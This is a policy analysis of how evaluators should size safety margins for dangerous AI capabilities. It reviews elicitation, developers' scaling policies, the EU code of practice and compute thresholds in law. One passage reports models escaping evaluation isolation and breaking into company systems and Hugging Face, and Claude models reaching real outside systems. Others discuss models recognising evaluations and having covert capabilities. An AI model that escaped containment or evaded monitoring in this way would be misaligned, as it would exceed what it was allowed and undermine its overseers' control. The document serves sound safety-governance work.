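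A gain that survives these checks is relevant whether the training taught the skill or only drew out one the model already had, as long as a realistic adversary could carry out the same training. Reporting scores at several levels of effort is therefore useful. Suppose a model scores 30% after training on 100 examples, 45% after 1,000 and 60% after 10,000. Someone who can collect only 1,000 examples of similar quality would probably reach about 45%, but the scores are still rising at 10,000, so they don't set a limit on what someone with 100,000 could reach. If the scores were 30%, 33% and 33%, more data of the same kind would probably add little, although better data or a new training method still might.

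## How large should a safety margin be?

If a model's score is still rising when evaluators stop training it, they have to leave room between that score and the level they consider dangerous. In METR's (2024) example protocol for autonomous agents, a developer measures a score, raises it to allow for later improvements, and compares the raised score with the danger threshold. METR did not say how large the adjustment should be.

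Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of a dangerous skill, and the threshold is 60. Whether the 20-point margin is enough depends on what it has to cover.

### What the margin has to cover

Part of the margin covers measurement error, which can be large. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. The same update raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, mostly because of changes to the tasks and random variation between runs. The error grows as models approach the top of a test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting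 harder to measure.

Evaluators can reduce some of this error by running the test again. Under METR's protocol, they repeat all the tasks until the 95% interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. They also have to correct for choosing when to stop, since repeating a test often enough will eventually produce a lucky result. But repetition can't fix a poor choice of tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third, so further attempts at those tasks would have added little information.

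The margin also has to cover elicitation that the evaluators didn't try. Even if they know of no quick, predictable way to raise the score, another team might raise it slowly, or by trying something with an uncertain payoff. METR warns that some limitations are easy to fix but never show up as a distinct kind of failure, so evaluators who study failed attempts may miss them.

The model may improve before the next test as its developer trains it further and users build better scaffolds. For a model behind an interface, the margin only has to cover the gains made before that test, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the result is bad.

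Once the developer no longer controls the weights, there is no such end date. Suppose people can raise the example model's score by 12 points in the first year, and the gain halves each year after that. A developer that keeps the weights behind an interface and retests every year has to allow for 12 points, which takes the score from 40 to 52. A developer that publishes the weights has to allow for 12 + 6 + 3 and so on, which approaches 24 points and takes the score to 64. With these margins, the model exceeds the threshold only if the developer publishes its weights.

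The result depends on the gains shrinking each year. They probably do eventually, since a weak base model can improve only so far, but nobody knows how quickly. If they stayed at 12 points a year, the model would cross the threshold before the end of the second year. A developer could plan only for the years before stronger open models make this one obsolete. That would limit the danger its release adds, but the model could still cause harm afterward. Theft creates the same problem for a closed model, so its developer needs a larger margin if the weights are poorly protected.

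### Four ways to set one

To compare methods, suppose the example model's 95% confidence interval runs from 35 to 45. Cautious evaluators would start from 45, which leaves 15 points for everything else.

The simplest method is a fixed multiple of training compute. The developer asks whether the model would stay below the threshold if it had used, for example, four times as much. METR used a fourfold increase as an example in its protocol. A developer can commit to this rule in advance, and it needs only an estimate of how scores rise with compute. If ten times more compute would add 15 points, four times more would add about 9:

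15 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 9

The fourfold allowance raises the score from 45 to 54, so the model passes. It would fail with any multiple above ten. It would also fail with a multiple of four if the estimate were wrong and ten times more compute added 30 points, because the allowance would then be 18 points and the total 63.

A fixed multiple also has little to do with how people improve finished models. A fourfold margin would not have covered the typical enhancement in the results Davidson and colleagues collected.

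A forecast from past gains uses more relevant evidence. Suppose four earlier models gained 6, 8, 11 and 22 points on the same test in the year after release. Adding the average gain of about 12 points to the new model's score of 45 gives 57, which passes, but adding the largest gain gives 67, which fails. Four cases are too few to tell whether a gain of 22 points is very rare or happens to about one model in four.

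This method needs a record of how much fixed models have improved, preferably on dangerous tasks, but hardly any such records exist. METR's work on GPT-4 is one of the few attempts, and METR offers it only as a basis for very approximate estimates. A forecast also can't include a method that nobody has invented yet, and it can go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she had concluded from the estimate for Opus 4.6 that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

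A third approach is to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, test it, and add a smaller margin for any further improvement other people might achieve. This replaces part of the forecast with a measurement. Suppose fine-tuning raises the example score from 40 to 50, with an interval from 45 to 55. The evaluators start from 55, the top of the interval, and have 5 points left for the margin.

The remainder should depend on how the score rose during training. If it rose from 49 to 50 as the evaluators increased the training data from 1,000 examples to 10,000, another tenfold increase would probably add about a point, and the model would pass at 56. If it rose from 42 to 50, another tenfold increase might add 8 points, and the model would fail at 63.

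This method depends heavily on good training data. With poor data, the score may level off early, and the evaluators may conclude that there is little left to gain. The curve also contains no information about new training methods, so the remainder has to cover those too.

A developer can leave a smaller margin if it tests more often. Suppose the example model gains at most 2 points a month. If the developer tests every three months, it has to allow for 6 points of growth, which brings the total to 51, so it can release the model. If the score does rise that fast, it will be 46 after three months, or 57 with the same allowances for error and growth. After six months it will be 52, or 63 with the allowances, and the developer will have to add safeguards. If the developer tested only once a year, the first total would be 69, and it would have to add safeguards before releasing the model.

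Frequent testing takes a lot of work. METR says even a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. A sudden gain between tests could also exceed the allowance. A developer can catch many such gains by testing whenever it changes the model, as well as on fixed dates. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) mentions one such trigger, a new assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work. Outside improvements are harder to catch because a user who builds a better scaffold doesn't have to tell anyone.

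Retesting an open-weight model can warn other people, but the developer can't withdraw the model. Of the other three methods, fine-tuning is the best because it measures what someone with the weights could do. The remaining margin still has to be larger than for a closed model. If a closed model's weights are secure, fine-tuning it before release and testing it frequently afterwards should allow a fairly small margin.

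### Six months until the next test

Past growth can give a rough idea of how much to allow for the time between tests. If a capability doubles every d months and the next test is t months away, it will grow by a factor of:

2^(t/d)

*Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months, for the trend since 2019. For models since 2023 the figure is 131 days, and for those since 2024 it is 89 days. These are the growth factors for rounded doubling times:

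| Doubling time | Three months to the next test | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Four months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Three months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 5 hours, the danger threshold is 12 hours, and the next test is six months away. If the safety margin is based on time horizons doubling every seven months, the model's projected horizon at the next test is 9 hours and it passes, but if it is based on doubling every four months, the projection is 14 hours and the model fails.

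The doubling time may now be shorter still. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising. If that speedup applied directly to a four-month doubling time, growth over six months would be about eightfold, with a range from 4 to 23 times.

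Different ways of analysing METR's data give fairly similar doubling times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less reliable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, the model's horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 to 12 hours before any growth, so the starting measurement may matter more than the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time.

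A bigger problem with using this trend to set a margin is that it probably overstates how much outsiders can improve a fixed model. The trend compares each new model with older ones, and new models often have better pretraining as well as better post-training. Someone improving a downloaded model doesn't get the better pretraining unless they switch to a newer base model. METR's own attempt to improve GPT-4 brought only a small gain.

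It may overstate the gain much less when the developer does the work. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4o had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and o3, released about a year later, had one of about two hours. If Brockman was right that OpenAI used a single base model throughout that period, it achieved about a 24-fold increase without new pretraining.

That increase doesn't mean o3 could improve another 24-fold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was in this easier range. A margin based on that early growth could be too large for a model already past that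 range.

### The dispute over large margins

The best argument for a large margin is that the biggest gains have been the hardest to foresee. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training improved models as much as about ten times more pretraining compute would have. For the example model, a gain of that size would raise the cautious starting score from 45 to exactly 60. A developer that allowed for only fourfold growth would have wrongly released the model, and if the weights were open, it could not have corrected the mistake.

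Against this, a margin that covers every possible surprise would put every strong model over the line. A rule that treats all of them as dangerous can't help a developer decide which ones need the most protection. Evaluators can also make a margin unnecessarily large by assuming the worst about each part separately. Suppose they expect missed elicitation to add 4 points, give or take 4, and expect the same from gains before the next test. The measurement error is still 5 points either way. If everything turns out at the top of its range, the model reaches 61:

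40 + 5 + 8 + 8 = 61

But if the errors are independent, they are unlikely all to be that bad at once. Combining them in the usual statistical way gives about 56:

40 + 4 + 4 + √(5² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 56

So the model fails by the first calculation and passes by the second. The second is better when the errors are independent, but they may not be. A new training method could reveal skills that the evaluators missed and also speed up later gains, which would make both allowances too small.

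How disruptive a large margin is depends on what happens when a model crosses it. METR recommended very conservative thresholds for its 2024 protocol because a developer could respond to a false alarm by first pausing to run better tests, which is less disruptive than going straight to expensive safeguards. METR also warned that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the answer it wanted. For an open model, a false alarm can block the release, because filters and monitoring don't work once people have the weights.

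Another objection is that test scores may overstate real harm, in which case evaluators who add a large margin are being cautious twice. The best evidence comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had no human guidance, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

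Only 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five people). In a survey before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

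AI may still have helped people in the trial. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing them.

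The gap between tests and laboratory work also appears when novices do tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. An evaluator who saw only that result would probably expect AI to help far more in a laboratory than Hong and colleagues found it did.

There may be a similar gap in software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred them from a general index of AI ability, so converting the index to time horizons may account for some of the difference.

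These results are a better reason to move the danger threshold than to shrink the margin. If trials showed that novices needed help from a model that scored 75 rather than 60, the threshold should rise to 75. The margin would still have to cover the same measurement error and later gains. The model that scores 40 would then pass by every method above, even with the largest allowances.

The novice trial can't justify such a change for current models. It ran from June to August 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because newer biology models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back and partly because people are getting better at using AI. A threshold based on the trial would need its own allowance for those changes until someone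 repeats the experiment with newer models.

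## What do developers' policies and test reports allow for?

Anthropic put a number on its safety margin in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a voluntary framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten it twice, and both rewrites removed numbers:

| Version | When Anthropic tests again | Effort to draw out ability | Margin |
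|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | 1% of compute | Sixfold in effective compute |
| 2 (October 2024) | After a fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements | As much as likely attackers would make | An informal estimate of later gains |
| 3 (February 2026) | No fixed rule for tests, but a risk report every three to six months | No fixed standard | No fixed size |

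Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. A developer that doubles its compute and learns to use it twice as efficiently quadruples its effective compute.

The sixfold margin has to cover both the growth allowed before retesting and anything the first test missed. If a model only just passes, six times more effective compute would take it to the danger threshold. Its effective compute can grow fourfold before Anthropic has to test it again, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 for missed capabilities. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training was about tenfold, which alone would have used up the whole margin.

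Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts text. Reasoning training can make a model much better at hard problems without making it much better at predicting text, so such measures could miss the improvement. The three-month rule was the backstop, because testing on a fixed schedule would still detect the improvement, though up to three months late.

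### Why the numbers went

In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it had fallen short of version 1 by October 2024. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not give confident predictions of that kind. It judged that these shortfalls had posed at most a minimal risk to safety.

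The missing prompts matter more than the three days. In the results Davidson and colleagues collected, asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes produced a gain larger than the sixfold margin. The missing prompts probably lowered the scores of Anthropic's newer models by less, but a margin offers little protection if the starting score could be too low by a similar amount.

Anthropic gave fairly good reasons for loosening the rules in version 2. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testing every three months had pushed teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. A share of compute is also a poor measure of elicitation effort. An evaluator could spend 1% of a large training budget on bad examples and learn less than another would from a few hundred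 good ones.

The replacement was harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition of version 2, called for tests on models without harmlessness training, since an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. Anthropic would also consider what attackers could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At minimum, it would do basic fine-tuning so that models followed instructions, used tools and refused less. It would consider fine-tuning for the dangerous task itself but was not required to do it.

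Version 2 also required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely accessible post-training. So the margin had to cover foreseeable improvements but not surprising ones. That is defensible for a closed model but would be a poor rule for open weights, since a surprising advance like reasoning training can become widely accessible within months.

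Another complaint was about timing. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an essay on the 2024 revision, points out that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full assessment. The essay says a commitment to do a full assessment at least every six months would have been better.

### What the current policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, is built around risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic has to describe the relevant threats, its evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place, and the remaining risk. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. The policy sets no minimum for that effort and does not require fine-tuning.

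Anthropic also has to publish an analysis between reports if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to do so after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules would cover a large gain from Anthropic's own post-training, but only if Anthropic notices the gain and judges it significant, whereas version 1 set a number and a date.

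A different part of the policy covers training by other people. For the most serious biological weapons threshold and for automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue strongly that attackers could not cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights. It expects this to require security that can stop very capable thieves. Safety then depends on keeping the weights secure, and what a thief could train the model to do matters less. This makes sense for a closed model that is already dangerous, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a model is weak enough for its weights to be published.

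These standards are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone, because if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the critic Nathan Calvin's main complaints is that the company dropped its earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

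Version 3.4 also defines one threshold in a way that hardly depends on test scores. A model meets the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a normal year brings a ninefold rise in effective compute, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold rise (9 × 9).

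A threshold like this avoids some of the trouble with elicitation, since Anthropic can observe how fast its own research is going, but it may give much less warning. By the time a company observes doubled progress, it already has the model that caused the speedup, so the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed in a similar direction. The first version, from December 2023, promised tests on models without safeguards that OpenAI had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, and further tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version calls for testing a model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available scaffolds. It gives the release of weights as an example of when to also fine-tune the model. OpenAI followed that approach four months later with gpt-oss.

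OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI commits to allowing for that uncertainty but doesn't say by how much. Tying fine-tuning tests to the release of weights also leaves out people who steal the weights, who could train the model just as freely.

In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising that framework again after Astra came close to the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

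The most relevant change for post-training came at the end of September, when OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Earlier policies mostly assumed that training came before testing. This proposal would require developers to stop and review the evidence before further post-training, which makes sense when much of the improvement happens at that stage. OpenAI is still working on the framework and describes full safety cases, as used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

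In its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it keeps models in isolated environments during research and requires one review before staff use and another before public release. These checks can therefore reveal a gain made in training before customers get the model.

Google DeepMind also started with numerical targets. In its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, the company aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By 2025, the framework relied on an "alert threshold", which the company sets low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Evaluators are supposed to give the model scaffolds and other enhancements that people are likely to build for it. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

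This is probably the closest of the three to the margin an evaluator needs, because it explicitly covers the time until the next test. But the company decides how large the margin is, and an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether a particular score left enough room.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about both elicitation and margins. Its safety chapter asks companies to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their testing has to match the "model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" wherever misuse is part of the risk. It also has to match how people are likely to use the model, including the tools and scaffolds it will have.

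Fine-tuning is one of the methods listed as examples, along with scaffolds, tools, prompts and more computation at the time of use, so a company could argue that some evaluations don't need it. That argument would be reasonable for a misuser who can only type prompts into a chatbot, but hard to make for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Companies must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under the code, the margin has to cover "capability improvements after the time of assessment", "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and the possibility that safeguards fail. METR's example protocol leaves room for much the same things. Like the protocol, the code gives no figure for the margin, which has to be "appropriate" for the risk.

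A company may also have to update the report it files with regulators if further post-training changes the model enough to undermine the original case for release. It normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. With some exceptions, the code asks companies to give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, after release.

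Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, which is voluntary, and Meta refused. The duties behind it are binding under the EU's AI Act, so a company that hasn't signed has to show in some other way that it complies. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards replace it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

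The code therefore carries more weight than a policy that a company can rewrite. But a regulator could fault a developer's elicitation only by showing that it fell short of the state of the art or of what misusers could do. Hardly anyone has published evidence about either for the most dangerous skills.

### What developers test in practice

The leading developers commonly test models with at least some safeguards removed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes running cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards to test the risks fully, much as Anthropic does. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling also included versions without the usual safeguards.

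Public reports of training a model for the dangerous task are much rarer. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the main example. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 in 2024 but relied on demonstrations from an older model. Meta reported no such training for Code World Model, and Thinking Machines reported none for Inkling.

Developers have mostly addressed models' refusals and have done much less to find out what the models could learn with more training. That may be enough until the next test for a closed model with well-protected weights. It is harder to excuse for the open-weight models, because anyone can do the training that their developers skipped.

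Thorough testing has also become riskier. During the OpenAI evaluations, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

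Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A wider search of about 481 million found no other cases as severe. An evaluator who trained a model on hacking before testing it would be putting a more capable agent into the same kind of environment. That environment has to be secure enough to contain the trained model, but the added risk isn't a good reason to skip the training.

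### Does a low score excuse weak elicitation?

Developers have answered complaints about elicitation by saying that it hardly matters if a test misses some ability when the model is nowhere near dangerous. When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some tests had lacked basic techniques, it added that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It also thought the lack of buffer predictions posed minimal risk while capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need such predictions later.

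That was a sensible use of effort at the time. If 60 is the dangerous score on a test and a model scores 20, an evaluator who underestimates the model by 15 points is still right that it falls below the threshold. With a score of 50, the same error would make that conclusion wrong. This argument therefore works only when the score is far enough below the threshold, and it assumes that the evaluator knows roughly how much the test could have missed.

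The distance has shrunk or disappeared in all three dangerous domains. In cybersecurity, better elicitation would not change Astra's classification, though it could still show how strong the safeguards need to be.

Anthropic reached this point earlier with biology. In May 2025, it applied its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

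Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out the threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, even though its policy required such a report only after a model crossed the threshold.

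In both decisions, when the company can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it takes the precaution of treating the model in some respects as though it had already crossed it. This is a better response to weak elicitation than pointing to a low score. It also costs more, so a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to keep concluding that its models are far enough below.

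### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR's reviews of several of Anthropic's risk assessments show how much still depends on what models cannot do. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), considered Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's own judgement rested partly on the limits of what Opus 4 could do. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak.

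METR (2026) made a sharper complaint in May. Anthropic had argued in a section of its February risk report that there was little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research, and METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. METR also published an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make.

One of the main claims in the misalignment argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. The report acknowledges that these abilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes or might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating for misalignment rose from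 "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

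This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The limited access somewhat weakens the finding of low risk. It weakens the criticism less, because a report meant to justify a conclusion should contain the evidence for it.

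If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, the conclusion needs an upper limit on those capabilities, including any that Anthropic's next rounds of post-training might add. METR could not set one from its own tests of Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report. The weaknesses it found included misreading subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model also chose poorly among possible measures of success and misjudged which information to prioritise. More post-training could plausibly improve all of these, and none seems to require a new base model to overcome.

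METR had much better access for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data, and METR was free to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered to its findings. Even so, METR thought the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Better access made METR's judgement that the risk was low more credible, but the models were no longer so far below the threshold that gaps in elicitation mattered little.

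## Do legal compute thresholds catch post-training?

The European code's duties to test models and leave a safety margin apply only to models that EU law classes as posing systemic risk. The main test is a compute threshold, a number of training operations (FLOP) above which legal duties apply. California and New York also use compute thresholds. The European and Californian rules explicitly include post-training, but they count only the operations it uses, not how much it improves the model or what the developer paid for the data.

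### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" (ones that match those of the most advanced models) once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

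The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute to include. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a model generates 100 examples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the compute for failed attempts in reinforcement learning should probably count too.

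The guidelines leave out some compute that can matter a great deal. A developer that distils a model from a larger one doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. It can also leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, generating publicly accessible synthetic data, and training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

The European Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model, including training after release. Giving an updated model a new name therefore doesn't restart the compute count. A developer whose model starts below the threshold has to keep adding up its compute and notify the Commission if later training takes the total above it.

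California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP and, after amendments, largely follows California's law.

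An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with post-training more directly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have created a new covered model with its own legal requirements. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. In October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's draft of a federal bill. The draft would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Depending on the final wording, such a law could displace the thresholds in California and New York.

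The European threshold might also change. The Commission can adjust it without a new act of parliament, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months.

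### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ for post-training. The total is 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is 5% below the EU threshold, so the Act does not presume that the model poses systemic risk.

The guidelines also allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as 1.2 × 10²⁵. Post-training in this example is 16% of the total, which is less than the permitted error.

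Now suppose the developer's post-training included $20 million of tasks written by experts. At $2,000 each, that buys 10,000 tasks. With Mechanize's figures of 64 attempts per task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, the model trains on 3.2 × 10¹¹ tokens. The guidelines give a rule of thumb for the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters, this comes to about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the attempts adds roughly a third, for a total of about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute needed to use $20 million of expert work is therefore less than 3% of the EU threshold.

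If the developer spent the same money on $200 tasks, it would get 100,000 of them and use ten times as much compute. The compute counted toward the legal threshold would rise even if the cheaper tasks improved the model less.

### When somebody else does the training

The European Commission uses a different test for a company that modifies another developer's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified model, with legal duties of its own, if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Otherwise it usually has no such duties. The table applies this test to four examples:

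| Original training (FLOP) | Training by the outsider (FLOP) | Added compute | Total (FLOP) | Result for the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 7% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | No provider duties |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 31% | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | No provider duties |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Becomes the provider of a model above the threshold |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 37% | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | Becomes the provider of a model above the threshold |

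In the first example, the outsider would have to use five times as much compute before the test applied. The original developer still has duties, because its model was over the threshold from the start. In the second example, nobody has duties, because the original model was below 10²⁵ FLOP and the outsider added less than a third as much compute. If the original developer had done the same extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

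The test can also give odd results when the outsider neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used. For a model that already counts as a systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. An outsider who adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the model in the first example would exceed that limit, but would be well under the limit if it knew the original figure.

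Several companies could also train the same model one after another. If three unconnected companies each added 30% of the original compute, the model would get 90% more training compute without any one company adding a third of the original amount.

California's law is even less likely to cover outsiders. It applies to a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, and none of the outsiders in the table comes close to that amount.

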